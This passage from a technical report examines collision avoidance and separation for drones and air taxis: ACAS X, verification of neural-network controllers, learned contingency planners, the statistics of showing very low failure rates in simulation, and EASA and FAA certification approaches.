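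This design handles missing reports better than the New York policies that Brittain and colleagues tested, which dropped a neighbour from the calculation when its report failed to arrive. A belief state keeps the neighbour and assigns probabilities to the places it could have reached. Engineers can also change the sensor model without recalculating the table, so ACAS X can accept satellite positions, radar or cameras if the source meets set performance criteria.

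However, the belief is only as accurate as the sensor model. If the modeled chance of a one-level error is 10% but reflections from a building have raised the actual chance to 40%, the system waits when it should act. A counterfeit broadcast can produce a belief that assigns high probability to the wrong state.

The averaging also ignores the benefit of a manoeuvre that would improve the system's view of the traffic, because the costs in the table assume that ACAS X will know the exact state from the next second onwards. A full solution of the POMDP would include that benefit.

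Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that collision avoidance logic optimised for one fixed pilot response can become less safe when pilots respond differently. They therefore included a range of responses in the optimisation. An automatic drone removes the pilot's delay, but designers still have to model how the other aircraft will behave.

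### Encounter models and the risk ratio

NMACs are so rare that replaying ordinary radar recordings would produce too few of them to measure safety. Engineers instead build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft meet, and use it to generate many artificial encounters. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory based its model on extensive American radar data. The ACAS X team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts, simulated procedures such as parallel landings, and added unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve.

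The team flew the same encounters with and without the system, then calculated the risk ratio by dividing the number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with the system by the number without it. An NMAC usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For example, if a million encounters produce 2,000 NMACs without the system, and the system prevents all but 90 of these but causes 6 in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless, the risk ratio is 96 ÷ 2,000 = 0.048.

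Kochenderfer and colleagues reported the same figure for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, which would leave about 179 NMACs in the example. ACAS X had 46% fewer NMACs than TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. But it issued 38% more alerts during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, which the optimisation model did not include.

The best New York policy had an almost identical risk ratio of 0.05, but this does not make the two systems equally safe. ACAS X was evaluated on encounters typical of conventional American airspace, whereas the New York policy managed whole flights along busy corridors. Air taxis could also have far more encounters per hour than airliners, so the same ratio could result in far more NMACs.

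### Versions for drones and air taxis

The airliner version, ACAS Xa, would be of little use to an air taxi flying at 400 to 1,600 feet. It withholds instructions below 900 feet on approach and 1,100 feet on departure, according to *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026). Rorie and Sadler asked pilots about lowering these limits to 500 and 400 feet. Other versions of ACAS X suit urban flight better.

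| Version | Aircraft | Standard | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Large drones | DO-386 | Published in 2020, FAA guidance due in 2028 |
| sXu | Small drones | DO-396 | Published, and a reference design for a wider drone standard |
| Xr | Helicopters and air taxis | ED-354 in Europe | Draft |

ACAS Xu can instruct a drone to turn as well as to climb or descend, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). It covers both last-second avoidance and the earlier task of staying well clear of other aircraft. RTCA, the American organisation that writes standards for aircraft electronics, specifies the algorithms in its 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020).

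A published standard does not by itself give manufacturers a route to approval. In a status report, the FAA (2026) expected to finish its guidance on detect-and-avoid systems for drones, which will cover DO-386, in June 2028, seven and a half years after the standard appeared. The FAA has moved faster on equipment related to ACAS Xu. In February, it put into effect new performance standards for detect-and-avoid systems and airborne radar, including a class of radar that supports ACAS Xu, according to Unmanned Airspace.

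For small drones, the main gap concerns encounters with each other. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) applies to small drones that meet crewed aircraft, mostly below about 1,200 feet, and sets safety thresholds for those encounters. For two drones, it defines only a measure of collision risk, based on the smaller NMAC distance in the sXu standard, and leaves the thresholds to future work, according to the summary published by ANSI. Most of the learned policies in the experiments above are meant to keep drones apart, so the standard has no threshold for judging them. A revision now under way will reconsider the required risk ratios.

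ACAS Xr is the version most relevant to air taxis. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, opened its draft of ED-354 for comment in March (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). In FAA-funded work, prototype equipment completed three flight-test events with planned encounters. The FAA report on these tests also records anomalies.

Pressure for ACAS Xr has grown since the 2025 mid-air collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport. A bill summarised by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require ACAS Xr on civil helicopters and vertical take-off aircraft in the airspace around the busiest airports. In November, House and Senate negotiators agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they were still negotiating the military provisions.

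### Neural networks in place of the table

Adding turns makes the tables much larger. To save memory, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the ACAS Xu table. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues describe 45 such networks, which cut the memory needed from over 2 GB to less than 3 MB. Each network takes the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict".

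The networks, with 300 hidden units each, were small enough to analyse mathematically. Each unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once every unit's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can check easily. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, so Reluplex tries to rule out large groups at once and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary.

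Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they checked never choose "clear of conflict" when another fast aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the drone. They also found an input that made one network violate another expected property. Random testing can miss such an input among billions of others.

These proofs cover the numbers that enter the network, which can be wrong. If the other aircraft is 1,600 feet ahead but its reported distance is 2,500 feet, the input lies outside the range covered by the proof, so the proof guarantees nothing about the output. Engineers can widen the range to include known sensor errors, but a wider range may contain situations that call for different instructions, in which case no single instruction is right for the whole range.

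Producing a correct command for each input also doesn't guarantee a safe flight. A network might command a left turn one second and a right turn the next, keeping the drone on a collision course even though each turn is defensible on its own. Ruling this out requires a *closed-loop* proof, which analyzes the aircraft's motion and the network's successive commands together.

Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, that the drone obeyed instantly and manoeuvred ideally, and that the intruder flew straight. By working backwards from collisions, they found starting positions from which the networks steered the drone into one. The networks had already been a standard test for verification software for years.

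The finding concerns an early prototype, not the published Xu standard. The FAA's collision-avoidance office also studied neural networks as replacements for the tables. Alvarez, Brittain and Young (2024) report in *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* that these networks could not match the standards' balance between safety and unnecessary alerts.

Cameras make verification harder still, because an image contains many thousands of numbers. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. They trained a second network to generate the camera image for any position of the aircraft, then joined the two. The combined network has only a few inputs, so existing tools could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.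 The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover glare that the generator never produces, just as the proof in the Xu case doesn't cover a false distance.

### Contingency planning over New York

Contingency planning has to deal with a wider range of problems than collision avoidance, which is a narrow task with a well-studied model. Alvarez and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory and NASA used contingency planning to directly compare learned and conventional methods. They simulated air taxis flying between 29 vertiports in New York, with up to 100 in the air at once. Each aircraft starts with 20 to 250 kWh of energy, which in training gave flight times of 2 to 41 minutes, and its battery may also fail.

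In the tests, the researchers placed a hazard area where most planned routes would cross it. Inside this area, degraded navigation could leave an aircraft unable to reach its next waypoint safely, which the study calls a loss of control. At each step, an agent could continue on the route, return to it, or turn by 1° or 5° towards another vertiport.

The conventional agent follows simple, readable rules. It takes over if the aircraft doesn't have enough energy to reach its destination, or if the probability of losing control at the next waypoints or the destination exceeds 20%. It then searches the corridor network for the shortest acceptable route to a vertiport, and if no such route exists, it looks for a direct path. The learned agents use D2MAV-A and SACD-A, the two methods from the New York separation tests.

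| Agent | Aircraft that reached a vertiport | Aircraft that lost control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | Not stated |
| Rules | 76.1% | 21.8% |
| D2MAV-A | 91.6% | Not stated |
| SACD-A | 95.2% | 0.07% |

Almost all of the rules' shortfall comes from the hazard area. About 2% of aircraft under the rules and nearly 5% under SACD-A neither reached a vertiport nor lost control, presumably because they ran out of energy. The learned agent seems to have avoided the hazard by flying detours that were too long for some batteries. Lowering the rules' 20% limit also reduced losses of control but left more aircraft with empty batteries.

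The rules were a weak baseline, and Alvarez and colleagues attribute the rules' poor routes to a lack of information about the whole area. A conventional planner with a map of the hazard might close much of the gap, and so might one that used dynamic programming to weigh energy against risk. The study varied the hazards but not the accuracy of the agents' information about them, so it does not show which method performs better when the battery gauge is faulty or the reported position is wrong.

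The learned agents took far more effort to develop. Their training used 798 million simulated flights, or 266 million flight hours. Each stage of increasing difficulty took about 68 hours on a supercomputer, and the researchers tuned the rewards by hand. After they introduced hazard areas, one agent began to forget how to avoid loss of control as it shifted towards saving energy, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. To reduce this, they doubled its store of past experience from 4 to 8 million steps. Rules instead need expert knowledge, which an earlier paper, *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Breeden, 2023), counts as a drawback of conventional planners.

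Alvarez and colleagues conclude that learned agents can meet complex safety objectives but are still hard to bring up to safety-critical standards. Both the agent and the simulator used to train it would need rigorous verification, and some of the learned routes were too odd for real operations. The learned agents' average performance varied by less than 2 percentage points between test runs, compared with 6 for the rules. An agent could achieve this consistency without any estimate of its own uncertainty, so the result doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that the learned agents understand uncertainty better.

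Their 2023 design let an agent land immediately, wherever it was. The 2024 agents lacked this option, although it may be the least bad choice for an aircraft that can't reach any vertiport. The researchers planned to add moving hazards and test the agents together with collision avoidance.

### What dense traffic does to conventional methods

Predictability is the best argument for conventional methods. ACAS X always gives the same instruction for the same belief state, and anyone with the model can recalculate the table. If an instruction looks wrong, an engineer can trace it to a particular penalty or probability in the model. A trained network's outputs are also repeatable, but nobody can trace a bad output to a single line of the network's design.

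Proponents of learning argue that this kind of exact calculation becomes impractical when many aircraft interact. A table that allows 20 values for each of the five numbers describing a pair of aircraft has 3.2 million entries, while a table for three aircraft, which needs nine numbers, has 512 billion. Looking up each pair separately avoids this growth but doesn't solve the problem of leaky corners. If one central computer plans all the routes instead, each new aircraft can force it to recalculate many of the others.

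A decentralised planner needs neither the giant table nor the central computer. In *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility* (Taye, Valenti and colleagues, 2023), each aircraft predicts where its neighbours could go, considers 2,250 combinations of speed, climb angle and bank, and chooses the one with the highest expected reward. To make the test hard, the researchers sent every aircraft through the same central area. They counted an NMAC when two aircraft came within 152 m horizontally and 30 m vertically. The results in the table are averages over 25 runs.

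| Aircraft | Computing time per decision, basic planner | NMACs, basic planner | NMACs, unsafe commands blocked | NMACs, adjusted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.17 s | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.27 s | 9.96 | 2.12 | 1.48 |

Computing time rose less than in proportion to the traffic and stayed well below a second, so it was not the limiting factor. Safety deteriorated much faster, despite a theorem in the paper that each aircraft can always choose a command that keeps it out of its neighbours' reach. The proof assumes that such a command exists, and in dense traffic it may not. When the version that blocks unsafe commands had no safe ones left, it switched to an emergency set that included bank angles of up to 180°, which would turn an air taxi upside down.

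Other conventional controllers have handled heavier traffic. Sabet's simulations reached 250 aircraft per square kilometre, with drones that shared their short-term plans. Some conventional methods can therefore compute solutions for dense traffic, although exact tables and central planners that seek the best solution for all aircraft cannot. Learned policies still have to be shown to be safer than approximate, decentralised controllers in the same traffic and with the same faulty information.

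An air taxi may well use both a learned policy for separation and a version of ACAS X as the last resort. The two would have to work together in very little space. The lanes in the New York simulation are 300 feet apart, and a standard TCAS climb of 1,500 feet per minute would take an aircraft into the lane above in 12 seconds. The aircraft in that lane, guided by their own separation policies, would then have to make room for it.

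## How much simulated flying it takes to show a low accident rate

Whether an air taxi relies on a learned policy, ACAS X or both, regulators will ask how often the whole system fails. The failure rates they accept for passenger aircraft are so low that no flight-test programme could measure them directly. Simulators can produce flight hours much faster, but the published tests of learned controllers are still far too short to show rates that low, and the results of longer tests would be only as reliable as the simulator.

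### Limits on a single failure

Engineers list what could fail on an aircraft and put each *failure condition* into a severity class: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. More severe failures have to be rarer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a stricter category for air taxis that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas. The International Federation of Airworthiness says that a minor failure in this category may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion.

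ANAC's *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a proposal from Brazil's aviation regulator, compares the limits for catastrophic failures. Each limit applies to one failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

| Aircraft | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Air taxi over congested areas, EASA | 1 in a billion |
| Air taxi carrying paying passengers, FAA draft | 1 in 100 million |
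| Air taxi with 2 to 6 passengers, ANAC proposal | 1 in 100 million |
| Small conventional aeroplane, FAA | 1 in 10 million or 1 in 100 million, depending on weight |

ANAC links the stricter European limit to existing helicopter rules. With few exceptions, Europe allows commercial passenger helicopters over cities only if they have more than one engine, while single-engine helicopters regularly fly over cities in Brazil and the United States.

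The FAA has since replaced its draft with a final policy. The Air Current reports that the final policy drops the stricter requirements for aircraft that carry passengers for hire. It sets four levels based only on seats and weight, so the draft's figure may not apply to a particular air taxi.

For the riskiest drone operations, EASA proposed a limit of 1 in 100 million for each catastrophic failure condition. Several commenters called such limits arbitrary and too conservative compared with those for crewed aircraft. EASA replied that the limits match the target levels of safety in SORA, a method for assessing the risk of drone operations.

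These limits all apply to system failures, not to how often aircraft may come too close together. ASTM's detect-and-avoid standard still has no threshold for encounters between two drones, but the system-failure limits indicate roughly how much evidence a safety-critical controller might need.

### Dividing an accident rate among systems

The limit of one in a billion comes from a simple calculation for airliners, which ANAC sets out:

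1. Assume one serious accident per million flight hours.
2. Assume that system failures cause 10% of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
3. Divide this rate among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves one per billion hours for each.

ANAC repeated the calculation for air taxis. It found 2 to 5 fatal accidents per million flight hours in Brazilian and American records of charter and air-taxi flights. It assumed 10 per million for a small air taxi, kept the 10% share and the 100 failure conditions, and arrived at a limit of 1 in 100 million. The recorded rates would give 2 to 5 in a billion, which is closer to the European limit.

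The division matters because small risks add up. Suppose 1,000 air taxis each fly 2,000 hours a year. If each of 100 failure conditions just met the European limit, the fleet would have a catastrophic failure about once every five years. If each condition instead had a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per flight hour, the fleet would have about two a year.

Designers also have to divide the aircraft's safety requirements among its systems. EUROCAE's *Guidance on conducting an AFHA and PASA for a VTOL* (2026) works through an example for a vertical-takeoff aircraft. A learned separation policy would get only a small part of the aircraft's total risk allowance. If the analysis treats an undetected wrong command as catastrophic, that command has its own limit of one in a billion or one in 100 million.

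Engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts, which are often high enough to measure. Conventional software doesn't wear out, so engineers rely on required development processes to keep errors out of it. A trained network doesn't wear out either, but its errors come partly from what it learned, so nobody can find them all by reading its code. Engineers may therefore want to test the network as a whole and count the failures.

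### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of flying n hours without one is

e^(−λn)

When λn = 3, this probability is about 5%. So if the true rate were 3 ÷ n or higher, the chance of n hours without a failure would be at most 5%. Statisticians call 3 ÷ n the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

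To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a developer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of 1,000. If a failure occurs during the test, the rate may still be that low, but showing it would take more hours.

| Failures in the test | Hours to show less than 1 in 100 million | Hours to show less than 1 in a billion |
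|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 470 million | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 630 million | 6.3 billion |
| 5 | 1.05 billion | 10.5 billion |

Real test programmes are far shorter. In July 2025, the FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift* set a baseline of at least 300 hours of flight testing for function and reliability, because these aircraft have little operating history. Bench tests can replace some of those hours. If an aircraft completed 300 hours without a particular failure, the upper bound on that failure's rate would be 1 in 100 hours. These flights can reveal common problems, but they can't show that a failure rate is anywhere near as low as the rules require.

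Alvarez and colleagues trained their contingency agents on 266 million simulated flight hours over New York. The same number of test hours without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 per 90 million flight hours, so large computers can already simulate roughly as much flying as the less strict limit requires. The training hours themselves don't count towards this bound, because the policy changes throughout training and often fails.

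Retraining also restarts the count. If a policy fails after 200 million hours and the developer changes the network to fix the problem, the earlier hours don't count toward the new network, which may have lost a skill that the old one had, as happened to one of the contingency agents.

### About 900 flight hours in the GPS filter study

In Zongo and Wei's study of false GPS positions, each episode had about 65 drones flying for about 500 seconds each. That is about 9 flight hours per episode, or about 900 in 100 episodes. If the observation filter had prevented every near mid-air collision (NMAC), defined here as an approach within 100 m, the upper bound on the NMAC rate would have been 3 ÷ 900, or about 3.3 per 1,000 flight hours.

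Most NMACs are not collisions, so the bound on collisions would be lower. As a rough estimate, suppose the drones are at the same height, miss distances are spread evenly over 100 m on either side, and the drones touch when their centres are 2 m apart. One NMAC in 50 would then be a collision, and the bound on collisions would be about 1 in 15,000 flight hours. That is still almost 7,000 times the limit EASA proposed for a catastrophic failure in the riskiest drone operations.

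With the filter, the reported rate was 0.01 NMACs per episode at several levels of GPS degradation. In 100 episodes, this is a single event. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6, which gives the following range:

| | Low end | Reported rate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per episode | 0.00025 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| Flight hours per NMAC | 36,000 | 900 | 160 |

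The true rate could be more than five times as high as the reported one, or 40 times lower. The count of one is also approximate. The published reduction is 97%, but a fall from 0.19 to 0.01 is a reduction of 95%, so the unrounded rate must have been lower than 0.01. The averages may therefore include more runs, or the researchers may have counted events differently.

The same data are much better for comparing the two versions of the controller. Over all 21 levels of degradation, the averages imply about 500 NMACs without the filter and about 40 with it, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain. A few thousand episodes can show that one controller is safer than another in a simulator, but not that either is safe enough to fly.

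The intervals also assume that NMACs happen independently. In dense traffic, one drone that brakes suddenly can cause several NMACs in a row, and all the drones in an episode share the same traffic pattern. Intervals based on the number of flight hours are then too narrow.

Other published evaluations are also short. The table shows the upper bound each would give if it had recorded no failures. The flight hours are rough estimates based on the published travel times and numbers of aircraft and episodes.

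| Evaluation | Flight hours | Best possible upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, merging air taxis | 25 | 1 in 8 hours |
| Choi and colleagues, crossing air taxis | 73 | 1 in 24 hours |
| Zongo and Wei, one setting | 900 | 1 in 300 hours |
| Brittain and colleagues, fleet of 100 | Up to 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |

### Making rare failures common in the simulator

Most simulated hours contain nothing dangerous. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more frequent and then corrects for the change. If x describes the random events in a run, p(x) is their real probability and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulation, the estimate from N runs is

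estimated collision probability = (1 ÷ N) × Σ p(x) ÷ q(x)

where the sum includes only runs that end in a collision.

Suppose a collision usually requires two faults in the same encounter, false GPS and a lost radio link. Each fault occurs independently in 1 in 1,000 encounters, and when both occur, 1 in 100 encounters ends in a collision. These faults would then cause a collision in 1 in 100 million encounters, so an ordinary simulation would need about 10 billion encounters to produce 100 collisions.

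Now the engineer raises the probability of each fault to one half. Both faults occur in a quarter of the runs, so 40,000 runs produce about 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of (0.001 ÷ 0.5)², or 0.000004. The estimate is 100 × 0.000004 ÷ 40,000, which is again 1 in 100 million. Its standard error is about 10%, and the engineer needs 250,000 times fewer runs.

The method can also give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose a flaw in the policy causes a collision in 1 in 10 million encounters even when GPS and the radio both work, which is ten times the risk from the two faults together. Both systems work in only a quarter of the 40,000 altered runs, so the expected number of these collisions is 0.001. The engineer will almost certainly see none and report a risk 11 times too low, still with an apparent error of 10%. Importance sampling works well when engineers already know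 roughly how the system fails.

*Adaptive stress testing* aims to find the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls the simulator's random events, such as sensor errors, gusts and the turns of other aircraft. The adversary receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. If no collision happens, it receives another penalty that grows with the closest distance between the aircraft, which guides it towards more dangerous runs.

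Suppose a drone's position error each second follows a bell curve, independently of the last, and two different 20-second sequences of errors both cause a collision. In the first, five errors are three standard deviations each and the rest are zero. In the second, all 20 errors are one standard deviation. Each error lowers the natural logarithm of the sequence's probability by half the square of its size in standard deviations. The total reduction is 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 for the first sequence and 20 × 0.5 = 10 for the second, so the second is e^12.5, or about 270,000, times as likely. Testing only sudden, large errors would miss this more likely collision, which is caused by a small error that persists.

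The adversary that Zongo and colleagues used in training generated false positions without regard to how likely they were, so an engineer can't tell from it which failures to expect first.

Engineers can also search directly through combinations of sensor faults. Five kinds of information loss, 60 possible start times and 10 durations give 3,000 single faults to simulate, about 4.5 million pairs and billions of triples. A search program can use the closest approaches from earlier runs to choose which combinations to try next.

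Such searches produce examples of failure but don't measure how often failures occur. An engineer can then estimate the rate with importance sampling around the failures found, but a search that found none may have missed the conditions that cause them. Only a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow.

### Errors that more runs cannot correct

More runs reduce the statistical error in a simulation but leave its assumptions unchanged. Zongo and Wei used BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with drones modelled on Amazon's MK30. They assumed that every drone's heading was accurate because it came from a magnetometer and inertial sensors. They acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing. Running more episodes would not measure this risk, because every simulated heading is accurate.

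The choice of sensor errors to simulate can matter more than the number of runs. For example, the two studies of the same delivery routes found very different NMAC rates for similar nominal policies under heavy GPS corruption. Repeating both experiments a million times would measure each rate precisely, but we still wouldn't know which is closer to the rate over a real city.

Rare errors are especially hard to model. Suppose one model of GPS error is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m. A second model is identical 99% of the time, but for the remaining 1% a reflection raises the standard deviation to 100 m. Over a whole flight, the second model has a standard deviation of 22 m, close to the first model's 20 m. Yet an error above 120 m has a probability of about 2 in a billion in the first model and 2 in 1,000 in the second. Recordings from a real drone would soon reveal the difference,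 but only if the drone flew where the reflections occur.

Engineers also have to make assumptions about traffic, because no city yet has dense air-taxi traffic that they could record and use to build an encounter model. Brittain and colleagues, for example, assumed a level of demand for New York. If the same airspace held twice as many aircraft as assumed, the number of pairs of aircraft would roughly quadruple. Another operator's policy may also respond to a conflict in a way that the simulation never included.

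Test flights can check some of these assumptions. If a simulator predicts ten passes within 500 m per flight hour, 300 hours of flying should produce about 3,000 passes, enough to compare their distances, speeds and position errors in detail with the simulated ones. Good agreement makes the simulator more credible for ordinary flight. Its estimate of the collision rate is still an extrapolation, because collisions depend on combinations of events that are unlikely to occur in 300 hours.

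Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh a very low simulated rate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a hazard that causes one collision per million flight hours. That possibility adds 0.001 × 0.000001 collisions per hour, or one per billion flight hours, to the expected rate. To support the European limit by simulation, a developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that no such hazard is missing. More simulated hours can't provide that confidence, because a hazard missing from the simulator never occurs in them.

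### Faults with a shared cause

Safety analysts often estimate very low probabilities by multiplying larger ones. Suppose a policy issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 flight hours, and a monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, an uncorrected dangerous command occurs once in a billion flight hours.

Now suppose that false GPS positions cause half of the dangerous commands. If the monitor uses the same positions and misses all of these commands, an uncorrected one occurs about once in 200,000 hours, 5,000 times as often as the multiplication suggested. The correct calculation uses the probability that the monitor fails *given that the policy has already failed*:

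P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(monitor fails | policy fails)

Aircraft designers already have to look for such connections. EUROCAE's *Guidance for Common mode analysis for lift* (2025) covers the motors and propellers of air taxis in EASA's stricter category. The European rules require that no single failure be catastrophic, with particular emphasis on shared causes, shared design errors and failures that spread from one system to another. A learned controller's inputs, many of which depend on GNSS, need the same analysis.

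Showing that faults are independent also takes a lot of data. Suppose two sources of traffic data each fail once in 1,000 flight hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If just 1% of the first source's failures also disable the second, that rises to about 11 times in a million hours. Shared causes add less risk than coincidence only if they account for fewer than one in 1,000 of the first source's failures. To show this, by the rule of three, a developer would have to observe 3,000 of those failures and find that none were shared. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take about three million hours of real flight.

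## What European and American regulators would require

No affordable test programme can demonstrate the low failure rates required of passenger aircraft, so regulators also examine how a developer built and checked the software. They have long-established ways of doing this for conventional software. EASA has proposed the most detailed alternative for trained networks, but its first rule proposal leaves out reinforcement learning. The FAA has published principles but no comparable requirements. As of late 2026, neither Europe nor the United States has a complete set of binding requirements for approving a learned separation policy.

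### Tracing code to requirements

Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software does what it should. Engineers write down what the software must do and divide this into detailed requirements. They link each piece of code to the requirement it fulfils, test every requirement and check that the tests have run all the code. They must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more evidence they need.

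The method suits a hand-written rule such as "slow down if another drone is less than 200 m ahead and getting closer", because an engineer can point to the lines of code that implement the rule and test them at 199 m and 201 m.

Suppose a network does the same job, with 36 inputs, two layers of 128 units, three possible commands and 21,635 trained numbers. The code that runs it only multiplies, adds and compares, and an engineer can trace all of that code to the requirement "run the network correctly". But the same code would also run a network that accelerates into traffic. The two networks differ in their trained numbers, and an engineer can't trace the value of any one of those numbers to a requirement.

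Testing every input is impossible too, since even ten values for each of the 36 inputs would give 10³⁶ combinations. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance, the agency accepts that nobody can check all the behaviour of such a system and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty.

Regulators can already add requirements for a particular project through a *special condition*. According to a consultation document from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, EASA used one because the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover explainability or the assessment of ethics. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) reported that certification projects were already applying its first two guidance papers through special conditions. A developer can therefore start discussions with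 EASA before the general rules exist, although those early papers dealt with systems that assist or work alongside people.

### Levels of authority

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they decide for themselves. The level definitions below come from a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, and the sub-levels come from the blog post. The drone examples are illustrations.

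| Level | Role of the AI system | Example in drone traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded traffic data |
| 1A | Improves what a person perceives | Highlights a drone on a supervisor's screen |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Recommends that a drone slow down |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help a person reach their goal, and the person can always override it | Slows a drone that the supervisor is directing |
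| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with a person | Manages the traffic together with the supervisor |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a remote person can step in when alerted | Controls the speed of every drone and reports problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Does the same without a supervisor |

A separation policy that issues a command to each drone every second would almost certainly belong in Level 3. With 65 drones in the air, a supervisor would face 65 commands a second. An override button would not make this Level 2 in any useful sense, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

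EASA also expects more evidence when the possible harm is greater, so a tool that steers an aircraft needs more than one that recommends a maintenance check. Under the latest guidance, a developer who demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall could claim a *net safety benefit* and use an assurance level one step lower than normal, though never for the most catastrophic failures. For a learned separation policy, most of the evidence for such a benefit would currently come from simulations whose reliability the developer also has to prove.

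### Learning assurance and the operating domain

Engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour to its code, so EASA examines the data or scenarios used to train it. EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the evidence that a developer trained and verified a learned component well enough for its use. The developer must show that the training data or scenarios are correct, complete and representative, and that the component also works in situations absent from its training.

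Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first half, the developer prepares the data and trains the model. In the second, engineers put the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it there, because the move can change the model's decisions. For example, if a policy scores "hold speed" at 0.501 and "slow down" at 0.499, and the aircraft's chip rounds both to 0.50, the selected action may differ from the one selected on the training computer.

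The developer must also declare the conditions in which the system is meant to work. EASA calls these the *operational domain* for the whole system and the *operational design domain* for the learned component, and the second must be described in more detail. According to the blog post, EASA treats the two as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace a command to the requirement that produced it can still show that the policy was working within its declared conditions.

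Part of such a domain for a delivery drone's speed controller might look like this. The limits are illustrative, though several match those in the simulations of false GPS positions.

| Condition | Limit | Can the drone check it in flight? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own speed | 7.5 to 36 m/s | Yes, if it has a reliable speed sensor |
| Age of each neighbour's latest report | At most 2 seconds | Yes, with a trustworthy timestamp |
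| Neighbours within 500 m | At most 5 | Only if all of them broadcast and their messages arrive |
| Position error along each axis | At most 60 m | No, unless it has another source of position |
| Duration of a large position error | At most 1 second | No, for the same reason |

The two limits on position error matter most for safety in this example, and they are the ones the drone cannot check from the reported position alone. It would need a second sensor or a reliable estimate of GPS quality. Limits on individual inputs can also miss contradictions between them. A neighbour that reports a speed of 30 m/s, but whose reported position changes by only 5 m in a second, may satisfy every limit in the table even though at least one of its reports must be wrong.

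### Explanations, oversight and monitoring in service

EASA separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that engineers and accident investigators need. A supervisor might need to know that a drone is slowing for another drone 180 m ahead and that its position data is poor, but would not be helped by seeing the values inside the network.

An investigator would want a record of exactly what the policy received, which at 36 four-byte numbers a second would take only 72 kB for a 500-second flight. An engineer could then rerun the policy without one of the neighbouring aircraft and see whether the command changes. That would show whether that aircraft affected the decision, but not whether the policy would respond sensibly to slightly different traffic.

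For Level 3, the latest guidance describes two kinds of human oversight, both meant to satisfy the EU's AI Act. Under *remote oversight*, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This works only if the system detects the problem early enough, and it may not if a false position makes the traffic look harmless. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person. This system resembles a runtime monitor, and its sensors must also be independent.

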